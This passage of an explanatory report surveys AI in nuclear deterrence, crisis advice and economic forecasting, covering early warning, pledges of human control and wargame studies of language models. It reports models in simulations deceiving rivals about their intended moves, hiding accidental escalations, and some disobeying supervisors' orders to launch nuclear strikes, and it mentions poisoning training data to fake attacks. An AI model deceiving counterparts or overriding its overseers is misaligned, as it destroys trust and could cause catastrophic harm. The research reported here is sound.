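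B can protect itself by committing first to reject unfair demands. But A has the same reason to commit first, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they could end up in a war that neither wants. Verification makes this problem harder. A threat from a machine works only if B believes the machine is real and A cannot stop it, so the inspections that make a promise credible can also make a threat credible.

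Patell and Guest warn that if the United States could make binding promises about its AI to reassure other countries, its rivals might try to force it to make unreasonable ones. They recommend looking for methods suited to limited promises, such as respecting other countries' sovereignty. A lock that keeps a missile out of foreign airspace is much less useful for extortion than a machine that can enforce any command. A state with the power to sabotage AI projects could likewise use it to demand concessions unrelated to AI.

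AI can make promises more credible only if rivals trust the machines that enforce them, leaders accept limits on their own future power, and the same machines do not make extortion easier. As of December 2026, these conditions are far from met, and fear of nuclear retaliation discourages preventive war much more than any promise backed by AI does.

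## Nuclear deterrence: warning time and the survival of retaliatory forces

Nuclear deterrence is safest when leaders have time to check whether an attack is real and know they could still retaliate after a first strike. AI could give them earlier and more accurate warning. It could also help a rival find and destroy the weapons they would retaliate with.

### How AI could buy time

An early-warning system uses satellites, radars and other sensors to look for incoming missiles. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the system needs 10 minutes to detect and confirm it, and an order to retaliate takes 10 minutes to reach the forces. That leaves leaders 10 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time needed for detection and confirmation, they get 15. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that extra time could greatly reduce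 the risk of escalation by mistake.

AI could also give leaders better information, because it can compare data from many sensors at once and does not get tired. Horowitz, a political scientist who used to work at the Pentagon, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that tired, angry or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes in war, and that algorithms might prevent some of them. Horowitz adds that leaders with more time are less likely to rely on snap judgements.

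The benefit depends on how governments use the time. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the head of US nuclear forces as saying his command will use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. If officials use faster analysis only to act sooner, leaders get no extra time to think. A rival could also cancel the gain by building faster missiles or placing them closer.

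### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. According to Messmer, he knew the system was new and thought the Americans would not attack with only five missiles. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, add that Soviet radars had detected no missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

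A system trained on more examples of sunlight on clouds might have recognised the pattern, and faster radar confirmation would have made Petrov's decision easier. But the Soviet system was itself meant to give earlier warning, and it failed in conditions its designers had not prepared it for. An AI trained without examples of such conditions could make the same mistake.

Petrov also used his knowledge of what a real American attack would probably look like, which was not in the satellite data. Engineers could build that knowledge into a machine, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

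A different officer might have believed this alarm, so one case does not show that people generally judge alarms better than machines. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi says that nuclear states have since tried to ensure that so much never depends on one person.

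### Why most alarms would still be false

Nuclear attacks are far rarer than outbreaks of war, so false alarms are an even bigger problem for early warning than for conflict forecasts. Suppose one in 100,000 ambiguous events, such as an unexplained flash of heat, is a real attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also raises the alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. For every 100,000 events, it would give about one correct alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

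Detecting every attack would hardly change this, because harmless events cause nearly all the alarms. Reducing false alarms and waiting for confirmation from a second sensor both help more. The United States already requires two independent methods, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a possible missile attack.

| What raises the alarm | False alarms per 100,000 events | Chance that an alarm is real |
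|---|---|---|
| One sensor with a 0.1% false alarm rate | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor with a 0.01% false alarm rate | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, each with a 0.1% rate | 0.1 | 91% |
| The same two sensors, if the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 10 | 9% |

The last row shows how much depends on the sensors making different mistakes. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should likewise use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. A second system would help less if engineers trained both on similar simulations.

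Petrov's reasoning fits the same arithmetic. If 1% of real attacks but half of all false alarms would show as few as five missiles, seeing only five lowers the chance of a real attack from 1% to 0.02%.

A crisis has the opposite effect. If leaders think one event in 1,000 is an attack, they should conclude that an alarm from the single sensor has about a 50% chance of being real, although the sensor is no better than before. If they have overestimated the danger, they will trust false alarms too much, just when a mistake is most likely to start a war.

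Nobody can check the 99% figure against real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to rely on simulations. They can measure false alarms in peacetime, but to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need to test the system on about 300,000 harmless events without a single false alarm. Even then, the rate could be higher in a crisis, which may produce events that rarely occur in peacetime, such as large troop movements and missiles on alert. Messmer warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

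An enemy could also hide a real attack from the system by hacking its sensors or corrupting its training data. A third party that wanted two countries to fight could use the same methods to fake an attack.

Keeping a person in charge is only a partial remedy because of automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments in which people monitored a system with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. They did worse than people without the aid, because they missed problems the computer did not point out and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, although people were supervising them.

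The wording of an alert can affect whether an analyst questions it. Depp and Scharre give the example of an AI that detects a missile being fueled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence, but if it reports "preparing to launch", the analyst may accept a conclusion that goes beyond what the AI detected.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear states protect some of their weapons by hiding them on submarines or moving them around on trucks. AI could help a rival find the trucks by combining images from drones and satellites. It could also help the rival track submarines with sensors in narrow sea passages. Either would weaken strategic stability.

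An attacker would need extraordinary accuracy to destroy a country's entire retaliatory force. Suppose the country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability 0.9. Ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is one in 38,000. If the probability is 0.99, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all is 37%. At 0.999, that chance is 90%. A country could therefore go from fairly safe to almost defenceless because of improvements in the attacker's accuracy that neither side could measure reliably.

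The calculation assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, but one AI system would probably make similar mistakes about many of them. In an extreme case, the attack might have a 90% chance of destroying every launcher and a 10% chance of destroying none. Ten of the 100 launchers would still survive on average, but the attacker would now have a 90% chance of complete success and a 10% chance of facing retaliation from all 100. The attacker could not test the system fully before a war.

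Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a successful disarming attack possible. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that even a large AI advantage may not let one country completely dominate another if nuclear deterrence survives. Without deterrence, they say, the leading country could be free to threaten and coerce its rivals.

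Horowitz doubts that finding the weapons would be enough. An attacker would have to locate all the launchers at the same time, often across a huge country, send their positions to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the attacker finds 99% of the launchers but hits only 90% of those it finds, about 11 out of 100 survive.

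Submarines are even harder to follow. Underwater drones trailing them would have to be quiet enough to avoid detection, and such drones have little power and cannot easily send messages through water. Monitoring even the passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would require a very large number of sensors. Solving these problems would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better algorithms.

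The two former officials in the ChinaTalk interview disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden. Vaddi thinks AI is not close to making the oceans transparent, but that even a 10% increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Chris McGuire is "profoundly worried" because AI is good at picking weak signals out of noise. He thinks the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years. He would still build the new Columbia-class submarines, but plan for the possibility that an enemy could find them.

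The practical obstacles make a successful surprise attack unlikely for now, but they are less reassuring over the decades a submarine remains in service. Horowitz accepts that the danger will grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts expect. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers on average expected AI capable of mathematical research to take about 45 years, but it took less than ten.

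The defender can also use new technology. It could move its launchers more often, deploy decoys, jam drones, or use AI to work out what a rival's sensors can detect and how to evade them. Building more launchers would help too, but could start an arms race. Countries could instead agree not to track each other's submarines. Vaddi doubts that the United States would give up its ability to track rivals' submarines. The United States wants its rivals' forces to be secure in peacetime, but would want to destroy those forces in a nuclear war.

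AI could reduce the number of nuclear weapons a country thinks it needs. Vaddi suggests that the United States might use conventionally armed drones, waiting nearby, to destroy an enemy's mobile launchers, for which it now reserves nuclear weapons. This could make arms control easier. But the enemy would then have to fear losing its nuclear forces in a conventional war, and might use them before that happened.

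### Why confidence matters

Horowitz argues chiefly that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their forces can survive an attack. A country that fears losing all its forces in a first strike has more reason to automate its warning systems, let junior commanders launch weapons, or fire as soon as an alarm sounds.

In the earlier example, a country that receives an alarm can launch at once or wait. Launching makes sense only if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected harm from starting a war by mistake. If the alarm has a 1% chance of being real, waiting during a real attack would have to be more than 99 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake to justify launching. If the chance is 91%, it would have to be only about a tenth as bad.

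More reliable warning can therefore make it more tempting to launch before the incoming missiles land. A country with forces that can survive an attack loses much less by waiting, however convincing the alarm, because it can still retaliate afterwards.

Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting than the United States does. Autocrats may also want it because they distrust their own soldiers and could see a machine that obeys every order as safer than an officer who might refuse one. But he points out that armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control of them, so even a vulnerable country has good reasons not to automate a launch. He accepts that there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

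Russia's Perimeter system shows both the appeal and the danger of automation. According to Depp and Scharre, the Soviet Union reportedly created it in the 1980s in case an attack killed the country's leaders. If its sensors detect a nuclear attack while it is switched on, it waits for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer. This guarantee of retaliation could let leaders wait before responding to an alarm. But a sensor fault combined with a communications failure could give that officer the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. Depp and Scharre would rather make nuclear forces harder to destroy.

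If Horowitz is right, a country can make a rival's AI more dangerous by improving its own. For example, if the United States became much better at tracking Russian launchers, Russia might rely more on automatic systems. American forces would then face a greater risk from Russian false alarms, even if the United States never intended to attack.

Trust in the technology matters too. Horowitz describes three stages:

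1. At first people expect too much of a new technology and stop checking its mistakes. He thinks this is the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability.
2. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it too little, even though it has improved. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore an AI that correctly identifies a false alarm.
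3. With experience, their trust comes to match how well the technology works.

The stages are a simplified model, and Horowitz says that accidents can push countries back to an earlier one. He also thinks a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it encourages people to check. Training can help, since his research with Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI are especially likely to trust it too much.

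Reaching the third stage may be unusually difficult for nuclear warning. Officers can learn how often a system raises false alarms, but without real attacks they can't learn how often it detects one. Developers also keep replacing AI models, so experience with one may not apply to the next.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Depp and Scharre warned in a 2024 article that countries could gradually automate more of their nuclear operations unless they agreed on limits. At the time, a US–China agreement was only a rumour. In a June 2026 interview, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they said that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence, military operations and office work. They also saw "modest progress" towards international agreement, because China had publicly accepted human control of nuclear weapons.

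Kimball (2026) says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to both conventional and nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired general, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence of any state planning to put AI directly into nuclear command. He was more concerned that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it.

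Governments have made several promises:

- **United States, 2022.** Its nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **United Kingdom and France, 2022.** The UK promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI. Both countries also joined the United States in a statement promising human control of nuclear decisions, which Shanahan notes did not mention AI.
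- **United States and China, November 2024.** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding. Vaddi, who worked in the White House at the time, says he would not call it an agreement, but counts it as a success that both governments published the same sentence.
- **United States and China, November 2026.** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Xi and President Trump had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

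The 2026 understanding could cover conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, but Bessent's account did not say what counts as a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

In September 2026, the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold further talks in November, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help one side explain that a malfunction was not an attack. But analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon.

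The promises rule out letting a computer decide by itself to start a nuclear war, but they barely cover the steps before that decision. A president could approve a strike because an AI had reported an attack, chosen the targets and recommended a response. Depp and Scharre ask whether it is enough for a person to pass on such a recommendation, or whether someone has to examine the data and judge it independently. When only a few minutes are available, approving a recommendation may be no different in practice from letting the machine decide.

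Some people want AI to have a larger advisory role. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), a Heritage Foundation analyst, suggests using it to estimate how China might respond to different American attacks. In his example, a model estimates a 10% chance that China would destroy an American base on Guam with a nuclear weapon and a 2% chance that it would launch a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Peters would treat the estimates as one input among several and leave the decision to people. But nobody could check whether such figures were accurate, and their precision might make them look more reliable than they are.

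It is also unclear what human control means after the first nuclear strike. McGuire insists that a person must make the initial decision, but expects AI to make many decisions once a nuclear war has begun. Uncrewed weapons raise a similar problem, because someone must still decide whether a nuclear-armed drone already on patrol should attack, and the connection to it may fail. The US military has lost control of drones before, including one that ended up in Iran. Horowitz points out that drones able to stay on patrol for months might make a small nuclear force harder to destroy, but he thinks most countries will not want to risk losing control of them.

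Promises of human control are hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer really checks an AI's conclusions. The promises also don't cover every nuclear-armed state. Horowitz lists public commitments by China, France, the UK and the United States, but none by Russia or the others. The countries most worried about a first strike may be the least willing to give up automatic retaliation, so the most important promises may be the hardest to get.

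Kimball proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear states, independent audits, and regular reports on how those states use AI. He also wants them to give up plans to launch quickly in response to an attack. Giving up those plans could reduce the danger even if verification remains weak, because an AI's mistake is less likely to start a war if leaders can wait.

AI can make nuclear deterrence safer only if its warnings are reliable in a crisis and the same technology does not expose retaliatory forces to attack. As of December 2026, AI probably does not yet expose the largest nuclear powers' retaliatory forces, but nobody can show that its warnings would be reliable in a crisis. Existing promises of human control do not guarantee either condition.

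## AI advice in a crisis: what simulations show

An AI adviser might talk a leader out of a rash attack, because it never gets tired or frightened and can read far more evidence than a human staff. Researchers can't test this in a real nuclear crisis, so they put AI models into simulated ones.

### What would count as evidence

The best test would give many experienced officials the same crisis and randomly assign half of them to receive AI advice. Researchers could then compare how often each group went to war and how much each gave up to avoid it. Both results matter because an adviser that always recommended surrender would prevent the war at hand but invite further demands. A good adviser should also give much the same answer when asked again, and it should doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

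Most studies take the easier approach of having AI models make the decisions themselves or pick a recommendation from a list, with no human leader involved.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries that could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models escalated at first, although Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare outliers. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis to both language models and national-security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with the details of the scenario. The study is one of the few to compare models with people, but its game had no nuclear options. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 test of 12 later models, in which some disobeyed their supervisor's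 orders and launched nuclear strikes, a problem that better reasoning did not solve.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, pitted three language models against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. That made 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn:

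1. Each model assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at the same time, so neither side could wait to see what the other did.
5. Territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further. A big enough lead ended the game.

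Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra severity was unintended.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were conciliatory, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 6.9% of the time. The other actions ranged from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

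The table shows how often each model reached each level, and how often at least one side in a game did.

| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | 14% |

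Press accounts often confuse these figures, partly because the paper contains two rates of 95%. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% as the rate of nuclear threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives it as the rate of nuclear use. The figure for use may itself be too high, because Payne's scale ranks threats to destroy cities above tactical strikes. A model that made such a threat without firing anything still counts as having reached the level of tactical use.

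The rates also count whole games, so a long game is included even if the action occurred only once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum essay with a deliberately misleading title, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or a more severe action no more than 11% of the time.

In the simulations, nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For tactical nuclear use and above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary written for his university, gives 25% for the same category.

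The models also deceived each other. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when little was at stake, which built trust, but when the stakes were higher it usually went further than it had said. This won games, but a government that followed such advice would find it harder to convince a rival that it was standing down.

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win.

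GPT-5.2 resorted to nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical use in one game out of six and lost all four games against other models. When it played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. With a deadline, it reached tactical use in all eight games and won six. In one of these, it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. Its reasoning was that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical weapon and won.

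If deadlines had made no difference, a split as lopsided as one in six against eight in eight would occur only about 0.3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the model's rival might launch a nuclear attack within hours, and whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat would destroy the model's political system. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

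The scoring may explain part of the change. A side that is behind on the last turn is certain to lose if it does nothing, so any gamble looks attractive if deaths don't affect its score. But if winning scores 100, losing scores 0 and all-out nuclear war scores −10,000, a strike with a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing such a war has an expected score of 50 − 500 = −450, much worse than accepting defeat.

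GPT-5.2's restraint was not always good strategy. Its opponents learned that it would not respond strongly, and they kept pushing. A government whose adviser always recommends restraint could have the same problem if its rivals found out.

The scenario about an imminent attack came closest to Petrov's situation. In a game against Gemini, Claude identified "significant gaps" in its military intelligence, warned that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent, and began by returning its forces to their original positions. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. A leader would want an adviser to respond as Claude first did, but one good response does not show that Claude would reliably respond this way.

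### Did the game cause the escalation?

Payne's rules favoured aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and in the scenarios, backing down would look weak and encourage other challengers. A model that made concessions would have been playing badly. The refusal to concede may therefore be better evidence about the game than about the advice the same model would give a real president.

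The accidents also made the results more severe, because they could only escalate an action. There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. Only one of the three all-out nuclear wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two happened when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choices, a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these two games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain. But in the many games that continued after an accident, no model ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended. A channel for reporting AI incidents, like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up, would be of little use to governments whose advisers kept accidents secret.

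Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst, and Andrew Reddie, who studies wargames, make a broader criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Wargames are normally used to study how people make decisions under pressure. Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings, so those doubts never enter the training data.

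*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal matters more than the model's training. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, which may also have affected the results. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goal and the way players choose moves.

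They agree with Panda and Reddie that such games are a poor guide to human behaviour, but think the models' behaviour is still worth studying because future decisions may come from people and AI working together. If the goal turns out to be the main cause, this would be only partly reassuring, because real governments give their advisers goals too, and "win the dispute" is a common one.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

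In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models directly for advice, using 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The rest concern arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them. The researchers varied which country was seeking advice and sometimes added sentences that made the situation sound more dangerous. This gave them 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

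In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. In the paper's example, Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the strikes continued.

| Model | Recommended a nuclear threat or attack | Same answer to an escalation question all five times | Recommended against joining in arms control |
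|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 37% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 72% |

Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. But how safe a model looks can depend on the test. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use less than once in 10,000 answers, but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's deadline games.

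Inconsistency is a more basic problem. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or attack. Someone who already wanted to escalate could keep asking until the model recommended it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking five times gives a 67% chance of getting that advice at least once.

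A government could get more consistent advice by asking the same question many times and using the most common answer, or by adjusting the model's settings to reduce randomness, but neither would make the advice more correct. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, but it recommended nuclear use most often.

The advice depended heavily on which country was asking. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because some of them may be sensible. Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional invasion. But if rivals consulted these models, one government could get calmer advice than the other in the same crisis. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and that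 some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike made less difference. It raised the rate significantly for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

Models that were cautious in a crisis did not always favor cooperating on arms control. Claude was among the least likely to recommend nuclear options, but it advised against arms control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini advised against it about 70% of the time. When the choice was whether to build nuclear weapons in the first place, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

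The arms-control figures probably understate how often the models would support agreements, because the only options were to cooperate or not. When the researchers added a "None of the above" option in a smaller test, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Real arms control consists largely of such conditions, including inspections.

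Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so nobody can tell whether a rate of 8% or 23% is high. Every model, even GLM, would be a calming influence if experienced officials would recommend a nuclear option 30% of the time in the same scenarios, but would make matters worse if they would do so only 2% of the time. The results also may not apply to the stronger models that the leading AI companies have released since both studies.

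### Can training or instructions make the advice calmer?

Simple changes can reduce escalation, at least in small tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising results from two changes that a user with little expertise could make. The researchers tested them in a 14-day wargame, using a small model with no safety training because they expected it to escalate often. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Switching languages is therefore an easy way to get calmer advice from those models, but tests in English may not predict a model's advice to a government that uses another language.

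Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training. Developers reward models for answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, which could discourage aggressive recommendations. If so, the deadline games suggest that such training makes a model slower to escalate but doesn't always prevent escalation. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint and ending wars, partly so that future models can learn from it.

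*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* proposes a narrower role for AI, in which a third party's system could veto an escalation but never start one. This would remove the danger of an aggressive adviser, but it could weaken deterrence if a rival expected the AI to veto retaliation too.

Calmer advice helps only if leaders use it well. A president might accept bad advice because of automation bias, or ignore good advice because it was unwelcome. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had to identify a military target in an imaginary scenario, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use the help appropriately, though the study could not prove this. Identifying a target is also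 much simpler than deciding whether to start a war.

### From simulated crises to real ones

Simulations are better at finding faults than at proving that a model is safe. If a model answers the same question with a nuclear threat one time and no escalation the next, that is a good reason not to rely on it in a similar situation. A model that does well in a thousand games may still fail in a real crisis, which could be unlike any of them. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. A model that repeats history in this way could appear to understand old crises but be useless in a new kind of crisis.

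The games also cannot show how likely real leaders are to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the difference may be due to the models' lack of human fear, but he also notes that people may have been lucky. No crisis between nuclear powers has yet led to nuclear war, so we cannot tell from history which explanation is right.

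Simulations may be more useful for thinking through a crisis before it happens. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was at stake. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. He uses the results to find dangerous paths, not to make predictions. Panda and Reddie also see a role for AI in writing scenarios and helping human players consider how an enemy might respond. Mistakes in this work are less dangerous because officials have months to find them.

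AI advice can calm a crisis only if it is reliable under pressure and leaders want help avoiding war more than they want support for a decision they have already made. As of December 2026, the models in published tests are too inconsistent to rely on in a crisis, and there is very little evidence about how leaders would use AI advice.

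## Managing the economy: forecasts, policy and planning

Economic advice is easier to test than advice in a nuclear crisis, because forecasts can be checked against new figures for output, prices and jobs every month. Central banks already use AI to forecast. Some researchers hope it could also choose better taxes and interest rates, and a few people think AI planning could one day replace markets.

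### Seeing the economy more clearly

Governments publish most economic figures weeks or months late, so economists estimate current conditions, which is called nowcasting. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search estimate 16 US indicators before their official release between December 2025 and May 2026, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The scoring gave more weight to figures that usually move share prices.

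The best model, GPT-5, was as accurate as the median forecast of the economists Bloomberg surveys, and the other models were somewhat less accurate. The models tended to be more accurate than the economists on production and housing but less accurate on inflation. On jobs, no model did noticeably better or worse than the economists.

A language model can update its estimate every hour. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of March inflation jumped from about 2.7% to about 3%, close to the official figure released two days later. That day, a report had shown an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve had published minutes warning about inflation.

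But a model's forecasts can also differ too much from those of economists. This happened with a single Claude model in a second test in July and August 2026, and it guessed the direction of the economists' error correctly only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model, one of which checked the work, differed from the economists much less and got the direction right 54% of the time. The team slightly beat the economists, though the test covered only two months.

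Central banks mostly use more specialised models. Since the end of 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB) has used one that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts past periods by indicators such as wages and firms' pricing plans. The model produces a range of likely inflation rates, which staff compare with their own forecast. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* that in two quarters of 2025 the range lay mostly or entirely above the official forecast for inflation excluding energy and food. Inflation was then 0.2 percentage points higher than forecast. The warning was useful, but the evidence comes from the bank's own staff and covers a single year.

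AI can also turn text into data. In *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT*, de Bondt and Sun asked ChatGPT to read two-page press releases about a business survey and score economic activity from −4 to +4. Adding the scores to existing estimates of euro area growth improved accuracy by about 20% on average, except in the two most recent years, when the existing estimates were already unusually accurate. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports that similar data, drawn from a central bank's notes on conversations with firms, significantly improved estimates of wage growth.

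More complex models are not always better. *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025) compared the two kinds of model in simulations and on data from six countries, including China, France and India. The traditional models usually performed better, and the best machine-learning methods were the simplest ones. Over half the world's countries have fewer than 100 GDP observations, and a flexible model can match so few points almost perfectly by fitting random variation that will not recur.

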